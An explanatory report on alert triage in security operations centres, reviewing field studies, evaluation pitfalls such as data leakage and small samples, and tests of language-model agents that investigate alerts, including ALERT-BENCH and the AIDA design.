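False alarms and benign triggers need different remedies. An engineer can rewrite a rule that wrongly flags a furniture sale. The rule that flags an old version of Java is already correct, so someone has to tell the analyst or the assistant that the old version is there on purpose, but often nobody does. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic from a new security tool that colleagues had installed without telling them. Another team misinterpreted a quiet Friday because the customer's working week differed from theirs.

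Incentives also affect what people escalate. Staff at firms that monitor other companies' networks said they escalated doubtful alarms to avoid looking incompetent or risking a fine. An assistant trained on those decisions would learn to escalate doubtful alarms too.

### Counting the causes at one centre

The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own contacts, and interviews with 21 people can't show how many alerts are benign triggers. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted benign triggers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois. They obtained 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and sorted the 14.4 million from the last 20 months by cause.

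| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The table has no row for false alarms, so any that occurred are among the unknowns, along with undocumented benign triggers and perhaps some attacks the centre missed. If one in 3,000 of the unknown alerts came from a missed attack, the number of alerts from successful attacks would double.

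The 0.01% also rests on only three attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. In that attack, in November 2021, an intruder took over a server through a misconfigured database, then set off most of these alerts by using the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. An assistant that escalated all 1,101 alerts and dismissed the 13 from the other two attacks would miss only 1.2% of the alerts but two of the three attacks. Teams should therefore count incidents as well as alerts.

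Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 raised no relevant network alert, so no triage assistant could have caught them from network alerts. In all four, the intruder used a compromised account. The account's owner or another user noticed two of the attacks, and other people or tools detected the other two.

Even alerts that looked hostile were hard to label. The centre automatically blocks traffic that matches high-confidence attack patterns, but about 39% of the alerts it handled this way were benign triggers. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

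After automatic blocking, about 13,800 alerts a day remained for a team of nine. If all nine worked an eight-hour shift every day, each would get a new alert every 19 seconds, so they can't have examined most alerts individually. The proportions may differ elsewhere, since this network is unusually open to outside users and the data exclude alerts from software on individual machines.

### Labels for a specification

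Yang and colleagues recommend that researchers keep successful attacks, failed attacks and benign triggers apart in training and test data. A model that learns to treat all failed attacks as malicious may raise still more alerts that nobody needs. If it learns to treat them as benign, it may ignore the patterns that real attacks share. With false alarms and unknowns added, a team's records need five labels:

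| Label | Meaning | What the team does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | An intruder got in or did damage | Counts any dismissal as a missed escalation |
| Failed attack | Hostile activity that achieved nothing | Blocks it automatically where possible and keeps the record |
| Benign trigger | The rule matched correctly, but the activity was legitimate | Writes the exception down where the assistant can find it |
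| False alarm | No security event took place | Corrects the rule |
| Unknown | Nobody established the cause | Reports the share separately and doesn't assume the alerts were harmless |

Failed attacks are the hardest to classify. Suppose they caused 27% of the invented team's 2,000 daily alerts and the team counted them as real attacks. An assistant that escalated 95% of these alerts would send the analysts about 510 a day, but they can review only 100. If the team ignored failed attacks, though, it would miss warnings. The database intruder had tried several other machines without success the day before breaking in. The team also may not know, when an alert arrives, whether the attack will fail.

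The hypothetical team is therefore assumed to have an automatic blocker that removes alerts about known failed attacks before they reach the assistant, so the team's ten attack alerts a day come from attacks that succeeded or might still succeed.

### What analysts ask language models

Recognising a benign trigger takes local knowledge, and analysts now use language models for some of the background research. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months. Australia's national science agency ran the trial with the security company eSentire, in eSentire's centres in Ireland and Canada, according to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*. The analysts mostly asked GPT-4 to help them understand evidence, and made the important decisions themselves.

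Analysts averaged about seven queries each per month, so the logs cover only a small part of their work. The logs also don't show what happened after each answer. If an analyst asks what a command does and closes the alert because the model's output labels it harmless, the analyst has made the decision only formally.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most wanted a model to assist with triage but not to automate it. False positives had been their usual complaint, but as they handed more work to models, they worried more that relying on them too much would lead to missed attacks.

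The models also produce needless alerts. One manager said a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

Interviewees disagreed about automatic action. One analyst considered it too risky. Another argued that responding late is more dangerous than wrongly locking an account, which does little harm because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said the company already used a language model on "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

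Thurner and colleagues recruited only people with experience of language models and presented over-reliance to them as one of five risks to discuss. The interviews explain the worry about over-reliance well, but they are weak evidence of how common that worry is.

### Assistants built inside working centres

Few field studies have timed triage with and without an assistant. For *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026), two researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC. They built an agent that gathers evidence from the centre's tools and drafts a report for the analyst. They then processed eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. The paper puts the saving at about 40%, though the recorded times add up to 36%. Average times depended heavily on the order:

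| Method | Ticket new to the researcher | Ticket already seen |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 15.9 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| With the agent | 10.0 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

The agent saved 37% on new tickets and 33% on familiar ones. The results are consistent, but each average covers only four tickets, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months in a university SOC and let experienced analysts use such an agent during the last four. Six analysts chose to use it, on 108 tickets. Three of them closed enough tickets for their times to be compared with their own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

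| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The researchers estimate a time saving of 30% to 50%. They compared measured times for reviews with the agent against recalled times for manual reviews, because the centre has no record of when an analyst starts a manual review. The measured times also include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was. A5's figures could mean a saving or a loss, depending on how many of the 19 tickets were routine.

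There is better evidence of how the analysts used the drafts. They reused some or all of the agent's text on 98 of the 108 tickets, but reached the same verdict on only 72. Of the 40 tickets the agent marked uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those involved one rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which can make a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set these up, but the agent had no tool for finding this out.

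The agent judged seven tickets malicious that the analyst judged benign. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six matters of judgement. Nobody independently re-examined the tickets, so an analyst's mistake would look the same in the records as a justified correction. A failure condition that treated every override as the assistant's error would reward it for repeating analysts' mistakes.

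Analysts put only three tickets through the agent in the first four weeks because they wanted proof that its lookups were real. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts used it for 48% of the centre's tickets over the last four weeks, although a new report layout may also have contributed to the increase.

Analysts can't verify everything in a draft from screenshots. On one ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any tool's results. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from. Analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on just 17 of the 108 tickets.

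Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months in a multinational's SOC for *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. They built tools for writing log queries, tracing the causes of incidents and finding machines that had stopped reporting. Analysts said the tools saved time, but the study reports no timings. The first query builder couldn't take in the details of an alert, so it filled queries with generic or invented values. Analysts used it more after the researchers added a field for logs and examples from the team's own work.

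### Defining and detecting alert fatigue

None of these studies tested the central claim about alert fatigue, that analysts become less accurate as harmless alerts pile up. Reviews of the subject can't supply that evidence either. Ndichu and colleagues found few field tests among the 87 core studies in their survey. They say a 2025 review of alert fatigue by Tariq and colleagues, in *ACM Computing Surveys*, is organised around three ways of dividing work between people and machines: automation, augmentation and collaboration.

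Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and accuracy of analysts who face too many alerts, most of them harmless. Ndichu and colleagues make this measurable with three quantities: the false-positive rate, the uninvestigated rate, and the fall in accuracy during a shift. They write the fall as

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t),

where Q(t) is analysts' accuracy after time t on shift. Each centre sets a tolerance for each quantity, and fatigue emerges when at least one exceeds its tolerance.

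Of the three measures, only ΔQ describes the analysts, while the other two describe their workload and its results and can both be high when every analyst is still attentive. Even ΔQ can mislead if Q is accuracy, because an analyst who closed all the hypothetical team's escalations unread would be right 89% of the time. An attentive analyst might score lower. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 SOC employees triaged real alarms from their own centre, and 83% of their decisions were correct. For detecting fatigue, Q should be the share of attack alerts that analysts recognise as attacks.

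A team can watch for several signs, but the evidence for most of them is indirect:

| Sign | How well supported | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts recognise fewer staged attacks late in a shift | Follows directly from the definition, but none of these field studies tested it | Harder staged attacks |
| The oldest unread escalation gets older | Good sign of overload, no evidence about attention | Absences, handovers between shifts |
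| Analysts close more alerts without running a query | Plausible, since interviews show that judging an alert takes local context | Familiar alerts, or an assistant that runs the queries |
| Review time shrinks | Weak | Practice, better tools, easier alerts |
| Analysts silence more whole classes of alert | Ndichu and colleagues list it as a way of coping with overload | Justified corrections to rules |

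Review time is especially hard to interpret. In the eight-ticket test, manual reviews took about a third less time when the researcher had already seen the ticket. A team should compare review times for alerts of the same type, early and late in the same shift. It will probably need to start recording when each review begins, since an ordinary ticketing system may store only when the ticket opened and closed.

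Counting queries is a useful check on closed alerts only if the log separates the analyst's queries from the assistant's. An agent that automatically looks up every address leaves a full record even if the analyst reads none of it. An analyst can also be right to close an alert without a query, for example after recognising a type of student tunnel they have seen many times. Written reasons are not a reliable check either, because the employees in the 12-person study could rarely justify even their correct decisions.

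Staged attacks are the most direct test of analyst fatigue, but a slow one. The hypothetical team stages 100 attack alerts a month, and its assistant escalates about 95 of them. To detect a fall in analysts' recognition rate from 90% early in a shift to 80% late in it, the team would need about 200 staged alerts at each end of the shift, or roughly four months of exercises. The other signs appear sooner, but each can have causes other than fatigue, so they are better used to prompt a second look at recently closed alerts than as proof that analysts are tired.

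## Tests on recorded alerts

Before an assistant starts work, a team can replay old alerts on which analysts have recorded verdicts and count how many it would have escalated and dismissed. A replay takes few resources and puts nobody at risk, and the team can compare the results directly with the limits in the specification. Staged attacks, by contrast, test an assistant that is already in use.

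Suppose the invented team has kept twelve months of alerts. It trains an assistant on the first nine months, chooses a threshold on the tenth and freezes both. It then runs the last two months of alerts through the assistant in order of arrival, giving it only the data the team's systems held at the time. Those months contain about 120,000 alerts, 600 of them from attacks. In this replay, the assistant might escalate 89 alerts a day, which is within the load limit of 100, and dismiss 30 of the 600 attack alerts, a miss rate of 5%.

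The load figure is more trustworthy than the miss rate because it doesn't depend on the verdicts, and an archive has no reliable verdict for alerts that nobody investigated. A replay also can't show how analysts would treat the assistant's escalations.

### Why training data must come first

A common shortcut is to shuffle all the alerts, train on 80% and test on the rest, but this can put alerts from the same attack in both sets. Of the 1,101 alerts that the intruder set off at the Illinois research centre, about 880 would go into the training data and 220 into the test. An assistant could learn the compromised server's address from the first group and use it to recognise the second. In live use, it would have to catch the attack without having seen it before.

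Test information that reaches a model in a way it couldn't in live use is called leakage. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on software that checks for leakage, describes several kinds, and all of them have counterparts in security:

- **Look-ahead leakage** uses information from the future. If someone recorded the 02:14 software rollout only at 09:00, a replay that includes the record lets the assistant dismiss an alert it could not have explained at the time.
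- **Label leakage**, which the paper calls target leakage, occurs when an input carries the answer. A field that shows whether a ticket went to the incident team is an obvious case.
- **Near-duplicates** make test alerts easy because almost identical ones were in the training data, as with the 1,101 alerts.

Testing on shuffled data can inflate a detector's score substantially. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) scored detectors on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model that made most use of patterns over time had the highest score on shuffled data, 0.99, but also the largest drop under stricter testing, 0.12. Another model averaged 0.88 across eight tests in which it was trained only on earlier data, and its lowest score was 0.77. Scores tended to fall in later periods, so a team should repeat its replay with several cut-off dates.

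Splitting by date doesn't remove every leak. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data on attacks against industrial control systems, points out that time windows can straddle the cut and that researchers sometimes set thresholds on the test data. To address these problems, *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) discards all observations within 30 minutes of the cut and sets its threshold using only the training data.

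Even a replay without leaks measures performance only for the period it covers. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) had a language-model agent triage real alerts from a large company by following written instructions. A second model repeatedly rewrote the instructions, and the system kept only versions that missed no threats in 100 past alerts. The researchers then tested the agent on 150 later alerts in each of four categories. It missed no threats in three categories but caught only 80.7% in the fourth. Because the system selected instructions for having zero misses on the earlier alerts, that score did not measure how the agent would perform on new ones. Chen and colleagues also explain why old verdicts go out of date. For example, once a company blocks a hostile address at its network boundary, an alert about that address may no longer need human attention.

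### A cap on harmless escalations

Ghifiardi and Rachman used data from an Indonesian telecommunications operator with more than 100 million subscribers. They trained on 559,792 events from 270 days and tested on 74,909 alerts from the following 90 days. Analysts had labelled 37,205 of the test alerts as threats and 37,704 as harmless.

The objective was to keep the benign escalation fraction at or below 10%, with looser limits of 30% and 50% as alternatives. The loosest asks for almost nothing here, since alerts picked at random from this test set would be 50.3% harmless. The study compared three methods:

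- **Reinforcement learning** trained a policy to choose actions that earn a reward, which depended on covering threats, acting quickly and avoiding false alarms. It described each alert with 128 numbers.
- **An isolation forest** splits the data at random again and again. Alerts that end up alone after only a few splits are unusual, and the method ranks them highest.
- **An autoencoder** learned to compress and rebuild alerts that analysts had confirmed as harmless. It ranks an alert higher the worse it rebuilds it.

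The second and third methods used only seven features, including the alert's category, whether it listed a source machine, and the time of day. These features are so coarse that the 74,909 alerts form only 503 distinct patterns. The researchers therefore ranked patterns instead of individual alerts, and their main test used the top 32. The last column of the table gives the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless alert. A random ranking would score about 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

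| Method | Benign escalation fraction, top 32 patterns | Patterns selected before it exceeds 10% | AUROC, all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0% | About 299 | 0.488 |
| Autoencoder | 0.7% | About 85 | 0.715 |
| Isolation forest | 4.1% | About 55 | 0.713 |

All three met the strictest limit, but that limit doesn't measure how many threats they missed. The reinforcement learner's largest selection with no harmless alerts contained about 11,000 events. Even if every one was a threat, that is only 30% of the 37,205 threats, and the other 26,000 would go unread. Of the isolation forest's top 10,487 alerts, 4.1% were harmless, and by the paper's figures the selection contained 25.7% of the threats.

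The low coverage is partly due to the small number of escalations. About 413 threats arrived each day, but 11,000 escalations over 90 days is only 122 a day. Even a perfect ranking would have left 70% of the threats unread at that volume. A team that adopted this objective would still need a separate limit on misses.

The result of zero harmless alerts is also doubtful. To see how people would handle the selected alerts, the researchers gave sets of them to four of the operator's analysts, with the scores and verdicts removed. The paper's figures for the share of threats in each set, based on the original verdicts, contradict its main results.

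| Set of alerts | Size | Harmless, according to the main results | Harmless, according to the analyst study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, top 55 patterns | 826 | About 10% at most | 62.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, top 32 patterns, minus the set above | 3,027 | 0% | 56.7% |
| Patterns that both methods selected | 149 | 0% | 60.4% |

The two columns can't both be right. If the last column is correct, these selections fail all three limits and do worse than picking alerts at random. The analyst who reviewed the third set escalated 22 alerts, and about six of them were harmless according to the original verdicts, which would be impossible if the set contained only threats.

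The ranking of single alerts raises a similar concern about the reinforcement learner. Of the top 10,487 alerts, 50.3% were harmless, no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to arbitrary ordering among tied alerts and regard the ranking of patterns as the valid one. Analysts review alerts, though, so a team would need to know which ranking its queue will follow.

The paper's other main claim is that the methods complement each other, because their top 32 patterns hardly overlapped. The isolation forest and the autoencoder had none in common. If most of the selected patterns are harmless, combining the methods would add work without adding much protection.

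### One field that nearly matched the verdicts

The operator's log system had put each alert into one of nine categories. That category alone separated threats from harmless alerts with an AUROC of 0.995, and the next best feature reached 0.830. Sorting the queue by category would have beaten every model in the study, including a logistic regression that the researchers trained on the verdicts as an upper bound. It is hard to explain why that regression scored only 0.798 when its inputs included the category.

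The models also relied on the category. Without it, the isolation forest and the autoencoder did worse than chance, and 88% and 87% of their top 32 patterns, respectively, were harmless. The reinforcement learner's first training stage used a reward based on the category too.

A field this accurate may be informative, if the operator's rules are good and analysts usually confirm them. It may also reflect label leakage. Ghifiardi and Rachman checked their program and found that it converts categories to numbers with a fixed table, so that step doesn't use the verdicts. They couldn't rule out that engineers had revised the categories in light of past verdicts. Analysts may also have read the category before deciding and recorded the verdict that went with it. In that case the replay measures how well a model reproduces the category, and dismissing an attack that the rules had put in the wrong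 category would count as correct.

A team can investigate this by having analysts judge a sample again with the suspicious field hidden. Three of the study's own analysts reviewed the same 2,000 alerts from outside the models' top selections and escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of them. Their agreement was no better than chance. One found 99.9% of the threats identified in the original verdicts, and another found 4.8%. It is unclear which analyst, if any, was right, so a miss rate based on the original verdicts is also uncertain.

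The two methods that use the seven features give the same score to all alerts with the same pattern, so no threshold can separate them. When the reinforcement learner's selection reached 300 patterns, its benign escalation fraction jumped from zero to 21%. By that count, the last pattern or two must have contained about 3,000 harmless alerts. A team that can read 100 alerts a day has no good way to read part of such a group. Because the 74,909 alerts fall into only 503 patterns, they also provide far less independent evidence than 74,909 different alerts would.

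Simple baselines help expose both problems. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) retested detectors that learn from graphs of which programs accessed which files and connections. The tests used later data, and thresholds were set without it. At a fixed threshold, a list of the program names and paths seen during training matched or beat the selected existing learned detectors on the main measures. The paper's new model clearly improved on the other learned detectors on only one of the four main datasets, the one with the most detailed records. Before crediting an assistant for good results on replayed alerts, a team should run the same test with a sort by severity, a sort by category and a list of previously seen items.

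### Moving the models to another organisation

Ghifiardi and Rachman also applied the isolation forest and the autoencoder, without retraining, to 237,783 events from an Indonesian government health agency. The AUROC fell from 0.713 to 0.468 for the isolation forest and from 0.768 to 0.473 for the autoencoder (the paper's main results give the autoencoder's starting value as 0.715). Both models did slightly worse than chance on the agency's data. Of the 33,289 alerts each model ranked highest, 61% were threats for the isolation forest and 63% for the autoencoder, compared with 66% of all the agency's alerts.

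Much of the failure came from translating the data. The agency used a different log system, which had no equivalent of several features. The researchers substituted a severity score for the category and a credibility score for the direction of traffic, and the login field was missing. The test therefore shows that a model fails when the meaning of its inputs changes, but not how the same methods would do after retraining on the agency's own alerts.

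Another weakness of the cap on the benign escalation fraction is that, when attacks are common, a model can meet it and still do worse than random selection. In November 2025, 80.5% of the agency's alerts were threats, and 26.8% of the alerts the isolation forest selected were harmless. That meets the 30% limit, but a random selection would have been only 19.5% harmless. By January, threats had dropped to 55.5% of alerts, and the isolation forest's figure had risen to 49.3%. A team that uses such a limit should always report the figure for a random selection alongside the model's.

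### Risk-based alerting

Risk-based alerting scores an alert partly by what else has happened on the same machine or account. A crashing document reader, a new user account and a large upload may each be harmless, but together on one computer they suggest an intrusion. Companies have reported large gains from this method, and at one, the share of alerts that were real rose from 7% to 33%. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) carried out the first systematic test in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* They reduced practitioners' rules to three hypotheses about which alerts are risky, added two of their own, and measured how well each ranks alerts.

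| An alert is riskier if... | Mean AUROC over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Many different rules fire around the same time | 0.87 |
| Many alerts occur around the same time | 0.81 |
| Its rule has a high severity level | 0.72 |
| Its type doesn't recur on a regular schedule | 0.57 |
| Its type is rare | 0.48 |
| All five, combined | 0.92 |
| All five, using only earlier alerts | 0.75 |

The combined score is a weighted average. For each dataset, the researchers used weights averaged over the other seven, so that no dataset helped set its own weights. The separation is only partial because the eight datasets come from five sources (one company and four testbeds). Three testbeds supplied two datasets each, so the weights for each dataset in these pairs partly reflect the same simulated attack, recorded by a different tool.

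Only the company's data contains real users' activity, and even there the attack was simulated. The method did very well on this data, with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00. In the other datasets, the share of alerts that came from an attack varies widely. It was 44 of 9,186 in one, close to the invented team's base rate of 0.5%, and 98% in another, which lasted 19 minutes.

The last row of the table matters for live use because the method reaches 0.92 only by looking at alerts from both before and after the one it is scoring. A team can use it this way if it is willing to wait, and Uetz and colleagues give 30 minutes as an example of the delay. That is enough for the hypothesis about different rules, which uses a one-hour window, but the two weakest hypotheses use a one-day window, so a complete score takes 12 hours. The researchers found that leaving those two out changed the results little,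 so a team could drop them and wait half an hour. A team that needs a score at once gets an average of 0.75, barely above the 0.72 from sorting by severity.

### What AUROC leaves out

Uetz and colleagues chose AUROC because it covers every possible threshold, and centres differ in how many alerts they can read. But each team uses one threshold. The hypothetical team reads 100 of its 2,000 alerts, so it doesn't matter to that team how well a model orders the other 1,900.

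Two rankings of the team's 10 attack alerts and 1,990 harmless ones can have the same AUROC, 0.92, but differ in how many attacks analysts find. The first ranking puts nine attacks at the very top and the tenth below 80% of the harmless alerts, so analysts who read the top 100 alerts find nine attacks. The second puts all ten attacks together, just below the top 8% of harmless alerts. Analysts who read its top 100 find none, because 159 harmless alerts come before the first attack.

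Real rankings fall between these extremes. If scores follow the two bell curves from the earlier calculations, a team that reads 100 alerts a day with an AUROC of 0.92 misses about 38% of attacks. The invented assistant, which misses 4.4% at that load, has an AUROC of 0.992. An AUROC that looks excellent in a paper can therefore be far too low when attacks are rare and analysts are few. Guerra and colleagues make the same point about rare attacks and prefer average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list.

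The risk-based alerting study also reports results at a fixed capacity. Analysts who read the top 10% of alerts find 43 of the 44 attack alerts in the dataset that resembles the invented team's, compared with about 29 when they sort by severity. In the dataset with the next lowest base rate, they find 50 of 51, compared with about eight. These counts are much more useful for a specification than the AUROC, though the invented team would need them for the top 5%.

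### How many attack alerts a limit needs

An assistant that misses one of 44 attack alerts has an observed miss rate of about 2%, but an assistant with a true rate of 10% would do at least that well in about one of every 18 such tests. A test with few attack alerts can't show that an assistant meets a strict limit on its miss rate, however many harmless alerts the test includes.

The calculation is simplest when the assistant misses nothing. If its true miss rate is m and errors are independent, the chance of no misses in n attack alerts is (1 − m)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

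m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n once n is larger than about 30.

| Attack alerts in the test, none missed | The true miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 19 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The first row describes a test from *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), which compared a triage agent built from a small language model with fixed rules on six synthetic alerts. The rules caught 75% of the attacks and the agent caught all of them. With six alerts, 75% is possible only if four were attacks, so the agent caught only one more attack than the rules. Lazer and colleagues present the agent as a demonstration of feasibility, and the test supports that, but their conclusion that such agents can reduce missed detections needs far more evidence.

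The next three rows match test windows in Chen and colleagues' study, which had four categories with 5, 19, 60 and 66 attack alerts. A system that caught all five in the smallest category could still miss almost half of future attacks.

Misses raise the number of alerts required. To support a limit of 1%, a team needs 299 attack alerts with no misses, 473 with one or 628 with two. The assistant's true miss rate must also be well below the limit, or it will usually fail the test by chance. Suppose the invented team wants to show before deployment that its assistant misses at most 10%. With 100 attack alerts, it can allow at most four misses, and an assistant with a true miss rate of 5% would pass only 44% of the time. With 200 alerts, it can allow at most 12, and the same assistant would pass about 80% of the time.

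This test is stricter than the team's monthly failure condition, which allows ten misses in 100 staged alerts. The monthly condition revokes authority the assistant already has, so it requires clear evidence of failure. Before deployment, the team has no other reason to trust the assistant, so the test should require clear evidence of success.

All these numbers are too optimistic because errors on related alerts are correlated. A standard correction divides the number of alerts by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of alerts per intrusion and r is the correlation between errors within an intrusion, from 0 to 1. If 300 alerts come from 30 intrusions with ten alerts each, and r is 0.5, they count as about 55 independent alerts. If the AI missed none of them, the test would support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 5%, not 1%. A team that wants separate limits for different types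 of alert also needs enough attack alerts of each type. At ten attack alerts a day, collecting 300 for each of ten types would take ten months, even if the types were equally common.

### Gaps in evaluation practice

Few published tests come close to these requirements. Ndichu and colleagues graded the evidence in the 87 core studies of their 2026 survey:

| Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Real alerts from a security centre, or use in one | 9 |
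| Public benchmark data or detailed simulation | 65 |
| Limited or synthetic data | 13 |

Members of the survey team co-wrote four of the nine studies in the first row, and colleagues without that conflict graded them. Only one of the 87 studies, also by members of the team, tested a method in more than one environment, so failures like the one at the health agency would normally go unnoticed.

Part of the problem is a lack of suitable data. About two-thirds of the studies on filtering used two public collections of network traffic, which contain records of connections instead of alerts, so someone has to run a detector over them to produce alerts to triage. The largest public set of real alerts in the survey, Microsoft's GUIDE, has 1.6 million alerts with triage verdicts but doesn't record how analysts investigated them. According to the survey, no public dataset has analysts' verdicts,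 records of their investigations and a long enough period to test how well a model that ranks alerts performs over time. The survey suggests at least six months.

Ndichu and colleagues recommend training on roughly the first 70% of the period, testing on the rest, and reporting how performance declines from month to month. They want filters tested at a fixed miss rate, such as 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 2%, a test needs at least 149 independent attack alerts with no misses. They also ask for simple baselines and for tests on data from other organisations.

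Studies rarely test a filter or ranker against attackers who know how it works and adapt to it. Replaying old alerts can't test this unless someone alters them. The survey also found very few well-documented negative results, so published scores probably overstate what a typical team would get from the same methods.

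## Controlled tests of language-model agents that investigate alerts

The models in those replays scored each alert from data that someone had already chosen. An agent built on a large language model works more like an analyst. It reads the alert, searches the logs, reads the results and decides whether to search again, so it can make mistakes in its investigation as well as in its verdict.

To investigate the encoded command that ran on the accounts server at 02:14, an agent might search the SIEM for the server's other activity between 02:00 and 02:30, then look up the account's recent logins and any scheduled changes. For each search it has to choose a name, a time window and a search term. If the logs list the server as ACCT-01 and the agent searches for "accounts", the SIEM returns nothing, even if the server was active all night. An agent that treats the empty result as a sign that the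 command was harmless will close the alert. That verdict is correct if the command came from the software rollout, but the agent would also have closed the alert if the command had been part of a real attack.

### ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a test that includes this search for evidence. They replayed a public log dataset with labelled attacks through a working SIEM, whose rules raised alerts as they would in live use. The agent receives one alert and can search the replayed logs by rule, host, user, address and time. The labels stay hidden until it has decided whether to dismiss or escalate the alert.

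The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day scenario, including 225 from attacks. Five agents each handled every alert, and each organised its reasoning in a different common way. All five ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Some of the counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Approach | How it investigates | Attacks missed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
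|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
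| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Using more computation didn't reduce the number of missed attacks. Direct-Prompt processed about 5,100 tokens (word fragments) per alert and missed the fewest attacks, while Chain-of-Verification processed about 33,400 and missed the most. All five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts. Each of the other 199 was caught by at least one approach, so for most attacks the available evidence was enough for GPT-4.1 to reach the right verdict.

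### What the agents did before closing an alert

The researchers also analysed the full record, or trace, of all 6,235 investigations. When every search came back empty, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The agents dismissed nearly all harmless alerts whether or not a search returned a record.

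Attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise, so this doesn't prove that empty searches caused the misses, but comparing two approaches makes it more likely. The percentages imply that Direct-Prompt and ReAct each missed 47 attacks after finding at least one record. When investigations found nothing, ReAct missed 69 attacks and Direct-Prompt missed 44, which accounts for all 25 of ReAct's extra misses.

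Self-review made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong, and in 74 of these cases the agent had found no new record since its first verdict. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong, which reduced the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67. Asking the same agent to check its work is therefore a poor safeguard unless the check finds new evidence.

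The agents also did not consistently search more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. The average number of searches before a dismissal was between 0.86 and 1.25 times the number before an escalation. Four of the five approaches had fewer successful searches before dismissals. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Part of this gap may come from the fact that most dismissed alerts were harmless, since routine events may leave few related records.

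### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It divides the work among four roles, three of them played by a language model. All four share a ledger and can add entries to it, but they cannot change or delete entries.

1. The **Strategist** reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round.
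2. The **Executor**, an ordinary program with no language model, runs each search and writes the result in the ledger. It records a search that found nothing differently from one that failed to run.
3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it. If it has used all five searches, it has to decide on what it has.
4. The **Adversary** receives the alert, the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks whether the ledger supports the Strategist's claims and points out contradictions or missing evidence.
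5. The **Judge** weighs both sides against the evidence. It then closes the alert, escalates it, or asks for another round to find a specific piece of evidence. There can be at most three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, but the rule for dismissing one is stricter. It must have positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. Under its instructions, failing to find related threats is not sufficient on its own. The model judges whether an investigation is complete enough, so a team can't check compliance by counting anything.

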